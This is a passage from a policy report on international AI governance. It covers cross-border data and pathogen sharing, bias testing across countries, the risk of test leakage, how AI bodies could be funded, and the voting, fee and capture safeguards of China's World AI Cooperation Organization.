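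AI conferences and journals could require authors to deposit their test data or report results by language, and a funding body could make deposit a condition of its grants. These rules would work on academics but do little to make a company share its training data, since it can sell a model without publishing an article. DNA data is also easier to pool than AI data, because laboratories in Lima and Oslo can agree on the letters in a gene, while people in the two cities may disagree about whether a joke is offensive.

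Free access also caused a dispute over money, because companies can develop products from sequences without paying the countries where the organisms live. In 2024, parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed that large companies relying on such data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue into a common fund, but the payments are voluntary.

### Why Indonesia stopped sending flu viruses

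Countries have sent influenza samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) since 1952. The laboratories track how the viruses change and help choose the strains for vaccines. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it feared Indonesians would not be able to afford it.

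Governments took more than four years to negotiate a solution, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. The framework does not bind states, but manufacturers must sign a binding contract to get virus samples from the WHO's network. Vaccine makers must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating about a tenth of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO and reserving a similar share at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute to its costs, with a combined target of $28 million a year.

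The framework shows that a body without regulatory authority can impose conditions on companies if it controls something they need. Its weakness was that it covered physical viruses but not their genetic sequences. Laboratories can now make a virus from its sequence, so a company may be able to develop a vaccine without requesting a sample or signing the contract.

Governments are trying to deal with this problem for other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) for later. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation.

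Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from the African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts and existing sequence databases, but they differ on where to keep the samples and data, the terms for sharing them, and when a company's obligations should begin. In September, governments were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to leave out influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

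Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that controlling access will work, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and governments may not be able to trace which sequence went into a product. He would instead attach the obligations to the approval and sale of vaccines, where governments have more power over manufacturers.

His argument applies even more strongly to text, which developers can copy from the web and which is very hard to trace in a finished model. A government that wants something in return for its people's data could set conditions when it buys AI systems, such as cheaper access or good performance in local languages. Controlling access is more promising for new speech recordings and medical records, which developers cannot copy from a public website.

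### Who decides what counts as bias?

The experts in Singapore's exercise disagreed about priorities. India's chose gender, religion and caste, South Korea's chose gender, geography and physical appearance, and Malaysia's chose race, religion and social class. Laws also differ between countries. The safety institutes used one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether models help people break copyright law, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

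A common test format can accommodate differences between countries if each country writes its own scoring rules. Users would then see a separate result for each country instead of one global bias score, but the results would be harder to compare. Governments could also misuse their control over the rules by labelling criticism of themselves as harmful or by leaving out a minority they mistreat. None of the nine countries' lists put disability or sexual orientation among the top three concerns, but models may still treat disabled or gay people unfairly. A global body could reduce the risk of misuse and omission by recruiting graders from several groups in each country and publishing their disagreements.

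### What if the tests leak?

Once test questions are on the web, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores rise even if the model is no better at anything else. The safety institutes put their multilingual prompts online, while Burkert and colleagues keep theirs private and publish only the scores and a few examples. Keeping the prompts private protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

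A body could publish half of a test's questions and keep the other half secret. If a model scored 95 per cent on the published half and 80 per cent on an equally difficult secret half, it had probably been trained on the published questions. The body would have to replace the secret questions regularly, because a developer that runs the test on its own servers can record them.

### Who controls the data?

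Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that Africans often supplied data, translations or tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and the method. In one project, hospitals in five African countries provided fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. The study credited its African co-authors with collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain this division of work.

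The joint tests divided the work in a similar way. Kenya's institute translated and graded answers in the first multilingual test, and in the test of agents it also designed tasks on fraud and phishing. Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in either test. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the work to lead. However, Canada's institute did not run models either, and the records do not show whether the two institutes wanted to.

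African partners led the collection of WAXAL's speech data and kept ownership of it. Ownership gives them credit and the right to reuse the data, but once they release recordings openly, they cannot get every copy back. Communities that want more control could allow use only under a contract, and the UN's proposed data framework would supply contract templates. For medical records, a hospital could keep the data on its own computers and let researchers send programs to run there.

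Too much national control over data would defeat the purpose of sharing it. Ashton-Hart, who works on digital policy at the consultancy APCO, argued in October 2025 that national "sovereign data" rules can make it harder to pool the datasets needed to reduce bias. If 50 countries each set different conditions, a small university may be unable to use the collection, while a large company can pay lawyers to work through the rules.

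### Can closing one gap open another?

More data for one group can make a model worse for someone else, as the losses in English and maths show. It can also improve how a model treats a group in one respect while worsening it in another. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, report that models trained to follow instructions in low-resource languages tend to give more unsafe answers than those trained in widely used ones. They reduced the problem by transferring parts of a safer English model, without further training. Developers can find and fix such side effects only if they test for them.

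Some conflicts between measures of fairness have no technical fix. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B would default. In both groups, the system flags 80 per cent of the defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
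| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of repayers flagged wrongly | 20% | 5% |

The system is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that an imperfect system cannot satisfy all such measures at once when the groups have different default rates. More data can reduce the number of mistakes in both groups, and a shared test can include a separate result for each measure, but a bank or its regulator still has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

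## Who pays and who decides

Test prompts, speech recordings and safety software cost money to make and maintain, and funders usually want a say in how the body spends it. An international organisation can give every member an equal vote and still work mainly for the government that provides most of its funding.

### What the work costs

Curl estimates that an AI body would need $5 million to $50 million a year to build scientific consensus and $1 billion to $10 billion a year for joint research. The budgets he drew on ranged from about $10 million a year for the IPCC to the $3 billion a year that governments spend on the International Space Station. Some proposals for an AI body would cost more than $100 billion in total, and many proposals included no funding plan.

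| Organisation | Main work | Recent yearly budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assessing climate research | About $10 million | Voluntary contributions |
| CGIAR | Breeding crops | About $1 billion (2024) | Voluntary contributions, mostly earmarked |
| CERN | Joint physics research | CHF 1.23 billion in members' fees (2026) | Assessed contributions |
| Gavi | Buying vaccines for poorer countries | About $1.8 billion in pledges (2026–2030) | Voluntary contributions |
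| World Health Organization | Health advice, programmes and emergencies | $2.1 billion (2026–2027) | Voluntary contributions |

Two of these organisations recently had to scale back their plans. The WHO's members had been considering a budget of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined, but settled on $4.2 billion. Gavi asked donors for $11.9 billion for five years, and they pledged a little over $9 billion. An AI body modelled on Gavi would ask many of the same governments for money at a bad time.

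Curl's range for joint research is probably too high for a body that only studies existing models. The planned US National AI Research Resource was to cost about $430 million a year, less than half the bottom of Curl's range. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, produces leading work while spending about $30 million a year on computing.

More money would not solve every problem. Curl points out that forecasts of AI capabilities are highly variable and subjective, and doubts that a bigger budget would fix this. More funding also would not persuade a government to share control over a technology it considers vital to its security.

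### Five principles for raising the money

Curl offers five principles for combining assessed contributions, voluntary contributions and earned income:

1. Set fees so that the members that benefit most pay most.
2. Be flexible with members that cannot pay, but have penalties available.
3. Make sure the core work could continue if every voluntary contribution stopped.
4. Adopt formal rules for earmarked gifts.
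5. Earn some income to reduce the burden on members.

The International Maritime Organization follows the first principle by charging members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by charging them according to their trade. Curl suggests that a joint AI laboratory could charge each member according to how many of its researchers work there. At CERN, Italy, with 16.1 per cent of the personnel, would then pay more than Germany, with 9.3 per cent, although Germany has the larger economy. He would cap fees and require hiring on merit, because governments might otherwise try to manipulate the count.

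A safety body has no obvious way to measure who benefits from its work. If it set members' contributions by their computing power, the United States would pay about three-quarters of the budget, and the body could hardly survive if the United States left. The UN limits this risk by capping any member's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent.

On penalties for nonpayment, Curl contrasts CERN with the UN. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece faced a choice between paying CERN and funding its own research institutes, so CERN temporarily suspended the fee and negotiated a payment plan. In 2023, the UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights over unpaid dues. Curl's idea of withholding model evaluations or emergency assistance from members in arrears seems unwise for a body concerned with safety, because a cyberattack that one of those members fails to contain can spread to members that have paid.

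The third principle matters most for a body that may have to publish unwelcome findings. Suppose it needs $12 million a year for permanent staff, an incident register and an annual report, and another $18 million for one-off projects. If fees bring in $12 million, the body can still publish the report after losing its largest donor. With only $5 million in fees, losing that donor could stop the report, and staff who know this might soften findings the donor would dislike.

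Curl would allow gifts for one-off projects, under rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could supply more than a set share of the budget, and the organisation would decide in advance which restrictions it accepts. For example, it could let a donor require that the money be spent on vaccines, but not that the vaccines be made in the donor's own country. An AI body could similarly accept money for tests in African languages but refuse a condition that they run only on the donor's cloud service.

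ISO earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) got about a fifth of its 2024 budget from publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. An AI body that sold its standards would keep them from some of the people it wanted to reach. If it sold audits to developers, it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was judging.

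### When the largest donor leaves

More than three-quarters of the WHO's budget came from voluntary contributions when Curl wrote. He reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. That motive is hard to prove, but the suspicion alone does damage. The United States, the largest donor, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. Its complaints included other governments' political influence over the organization and the size of its own payments.

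The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the WHO had cut its planned spending by a fifth and was eliminating nearly a quarter of its jobs. Other donors had also reduced their aid, so the United States was not solely responsible for these cuts.

Assessed contributions gave the WHO only limited protection. The United States left owing about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO has no practical way to collect it. Members have still decided to rely more on these contributions. In 2022 they agreed to raise them in stages towards half of the core budget, and in 2025 they approved another 20 per cent increase. The money would at least come from nearly 200 governments, which are unlikely to all leave at once.

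On 7 January 2026 President Trump also ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 other international bodies. Eco-Business reported that these included the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The order also covered the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, the UN University and the panel that assesses research on biodiversity.

The IPCC lost a large donor in the United States, but losing American expertise may hurt it more, because expertise is harder to replace. The IPCC's budget is modest, and when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, Britain doubled its contribution and France promised to help cover the rest. In February 2025 the second Trump administration kept American delegates away from an IPCC meeting in China, and NASA cancelled a contract for staff who supported the report on cutting emissions. American scientists can still write for the IPCC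 if other organisations nominate them.

An AI body could probably survive the loss of American money in the same way, if its budget were small. American models and computing power would be much harder to replace. But the January order did not cover the ITU, the OECD or the IAEA, so an administration that rejects climate assessments may still want a seat where governments write technical standards. Founders who want to keep the United States as a member might do better to begin with standards or testing than with policy assessments.

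### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most complete current example of an AI body with its own fees, gifts and votes. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The UN secretary-general attended, but WAICO is not part of the UN.

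Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries and address risks together. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO has six functions:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- cooperating on capacity building
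- aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- cooperating on research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance in step with the UN's work
- working with other international organisations

A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chair, taking fair regional balance into account, and can set up further committees. Any state can apply to join, and any member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

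Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, with sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Neither India nor any EU member had signed. The total had reached 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

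The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had led the way in ratifying and was still working to make the organisation operational (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). If China was the first to ratify, WAICO needed two more ratifications. SESEC described WAICO's leadership as still unsettled in the months after the signing, so the organisation had a headquarters city before it had a working staff.

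### How many votes a decision needs

Each member has one vote, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Sytnik, 2026), which relies on the text published in Russia. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which international organisations normally take to exclude abstaining members. At least two-thirds of all members must attend.

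With 29 members, a two-thirds quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65 per cent of 20.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

A decision can therefore pass with the support of slightly less than half the members. China has no veto. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal.

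Magliveras also warns that when WAICO has only three members, a single vote could carry a decision. This could happen if two members attended and one abstained. If both voted, they would have to agree.

A very small Council is a concern even if no member abstains, because its early decisions may last. The agreement leaves the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of fees to the Council, and three members could adopt them before anyone else has ratified. The International Organization for Mediation, which China founded and which is based in Hong Kong, began work in August 2025 after three countries (China, Nicaragua and Venezuela) had ratified its convention, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. Nicaragua and Venezuela have also signed the WAICO agreement.

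### Fees and gifts

WAICO members will pay yearly fees based on their class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Each class stands for a number of units, from half a unit for some of the poorest members to 50 for the largest payers. WAICO's Council can also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose a postal scale, which is unrelated to how much AI a country makes or uses. They may have chosen it because nearly every country already has a class, which left them less to negotiate.

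Suppose, hypothetically, that the members' classes add up to 200 units and WAICO's annual budget is $20 million, so each unit costs $100,000. A member in the highest class would pay $5 million, a quarter of the budget, and one in the lowest would pay $50,000. No single member would dominate the budget with fees on this scale.

Gifts could let one donor supply most of WAICO's budget. WAICO may also take money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. If the $5 million payer in the example donated another $20 million, it would supply $25 million of the $40 million total but still have only one vote. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may restrict or distort WAICO's purposes. In describing these rules, Magliveras mentions neither a minimum number of donors nor a cap on any donor's share, the two limits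 that Daugirdas recommends. The Council could add both to its financial regulations.

### A seat for developing countries, or an audience for China

WAICO's supporters point out that many developing countries had no part in earlier AI governance initiatives. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Lesotho, which has no vote in the network of AI safety institutes, will have the same vote as China in WAICO.

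Members also expect practical help. China promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Even if all of them went to the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 places a year. That could matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but not to a country the size of Indonesia. The promise came from China rather than WAICO, so members cannot decide through the Council how to use the places.

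Critics expect China to dominate whatever the voting rules are. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that organisations gain influence by training officials, coordinating research and bringing governments together. Officials who learn China's approach in Shanghai may then support it at the UN and elsewhere. He thinks this approach puts state control ahead of human rights. But for now he considers China's leadership of AI governance more an aspiration than a fact.

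The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative* describes access to Chinese AI as a tool for long-term influence. Ukraine is not a neutral observer, since it is at war with Russia, a founding member of WAICO. Sytnik might be expected to favour WAICO, since she sits on a Russian expert council for the BRICS group of emerging economies, but she also asks whether it will turn the developing world's numbers into technological strength or mainly extend Chinese influence. She asks this because a minority of countries controls the models, computing power and data.

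On present evidence, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, regards WAICO as a way to group projects that China already ran with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents, so she thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a writer of norms. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model also adopts that model's behavior, including which questions it refuses, unless someone retrains it. This can happen with or without WAICO, and American models spread their makers' choices abroad in the same way.

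Blablová also thinks WAICO could improve safety well beyond its membership if it encouraged Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. WAICO's members use these models, so they would have a good reason to ask for more testing.

Outsiders could use the Council's records to assess China's influence. A vote that China lost on something it cared about would be strong evidence that the members are equal in practice. Consensus decisions are much less informative, because members may agree with China or may have decided that objecting was not worth the trouble. Researchers could also check whether members' AI laws moved closer to China's after they joined, compared with the laws of similar countries that stayed out.

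Many members have so far avoided choosing a side. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil and Senegal had joined the Global Partnership on AI. Avoiding a choice may become harder. Stanciuc reported in August that the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. If governments have to choose, the voting rules in either camp will matter less to them than which country's chips and models they need.

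### Whether any of this is regulation

None of WAICO's six functions gives it regulatory authority. Aligning governance rules and technical standards comes closest, but in Magliveras's account the agreement gives WAICO no power to inspect, license or punish. He speculates that it might one day produce legally binding principles, but enforcing them would require powers beyond the functions he lists. Chinese officials have presented WAICO as a platform for exchange that will not put unnecessary limits on members' AI development or stop them from working with others, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026).

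Some supporters describe a more ambitious role for WAICO. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's claim that the organisation will coordinate risk categories for large models, set transparency standards, respond to cross-border AI attacks and run a dedicated fund for training and computing. Magliveras mentions no such fund. The risk categories would be voluntary unless governments adopted them.

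Members could make the categories binding by citing them in laws or government contracts. They might also argue that the categories count as international standards under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Other governments would probably dispute that, but the members' argument would be stronger because WAICO is open to every state.

### Safeguards against capture

A body is captured when it serves one interest at the expense of its stated purpose. Rules that protect it from a powerful state may not protect it from a donor or a company.

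| Capture by | Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | One vote per member | CERN, WAICO | Does not limit influence through money, staff or location |
| A state | Weighted votes, with unanimity on important matters | ITER, the fusion project | One member can block a decision |
| A state | Limits on experts from one country | UN AI panel | May exclude qualified people |
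| A donor | Fees that cover the core work | CERN | Governments dislike paying them |
| A donor | A cap on any one donor's share | Daugirdas's proposal | The body may have to refuse money it needs |
| A company | Membership of technical groups only | ITU | Company engineers may still shape the text |
| A company | Disclosure of interests | UN AI panel | Reveals a conflict without removing it |

Weighted voting can show more openly than equal voting who has the power. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the EU has about 45 per cent of the votes at ITER and every other member has about 10 per cent. The EU therefore needs only one partner for a simple majority, but many matters require unanimity. Requiring unanimity suits seven members building one machine, but in a body of 38 that had to publish a warning about one member's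 AI, it would give that member a veto.

A powerful founder may accept less control in return for legitimacy. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite communications network alone, but gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international project, Intelsat. The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of Intelsat's votes in 1964, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped any one member at 40 per cent. This suggests that members can negotiate a founder's share downwards once the organisation is useful to them. China could also have continued to train foreign officials without WAICO. By creating it, China gained partners and prestige but gave those partners the formal power to outvote it.

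Equal voting can also deter a large state from joining. Forethought reports that the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining in international waters, failed to win over the United States without weighted voting. An AI body that needs both the United States and China may face the same demand for weighted voting.

Voting rules do little to restrain a state that hosts the headquarters and supplies much of the staff. The founders could require that the head of the secretariat come from another country, limit the number of staff of any one nationality, and publish what the host pays for. These measures matter more in a small organisation, where a few officials write most of the papers that members vote on.

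Caps on gifts work well only when there are several donors. Suppose one country offers $10 million for a testing programme and all the other donors together offer $2 million. If no donor may supply more than half of the budget, the body can accept only $2 million of the $10 million. A founder can soften the rule by letting a large donor pay more in the first few years, as long as its permitted share falls on a fixed schedule.

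Companies pose a different problem because they have knowledge that the body needs. At the ITU, they can join one or more technical sectors as full sector members or associates, according to *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law*. Governments keep the votes at the conference that sets the ITU's budget and elects its leaders. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a commentary for a Chinese broadcaster, said companies would have voting rights under the original WAICO proposal. The agreement that countries signed allows companies to donate but limits membership to states.

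A company may gain more from being matched with customers through WAICO than from having a vote in it. If the organisation matches a health ministry with a supplier of diagnostic software, the supplier gains a customer and perhaps a whole country's data. The Council could require at least three offers for each match, let the ministry test the systems on its own patients' scans before choosing, and publish which companies win. CERN already publishes how its contracts are distributed among members. If Chinese companies won nearly all of WAICO's matches, the other members would see this in the figures and could vote to change the rules.
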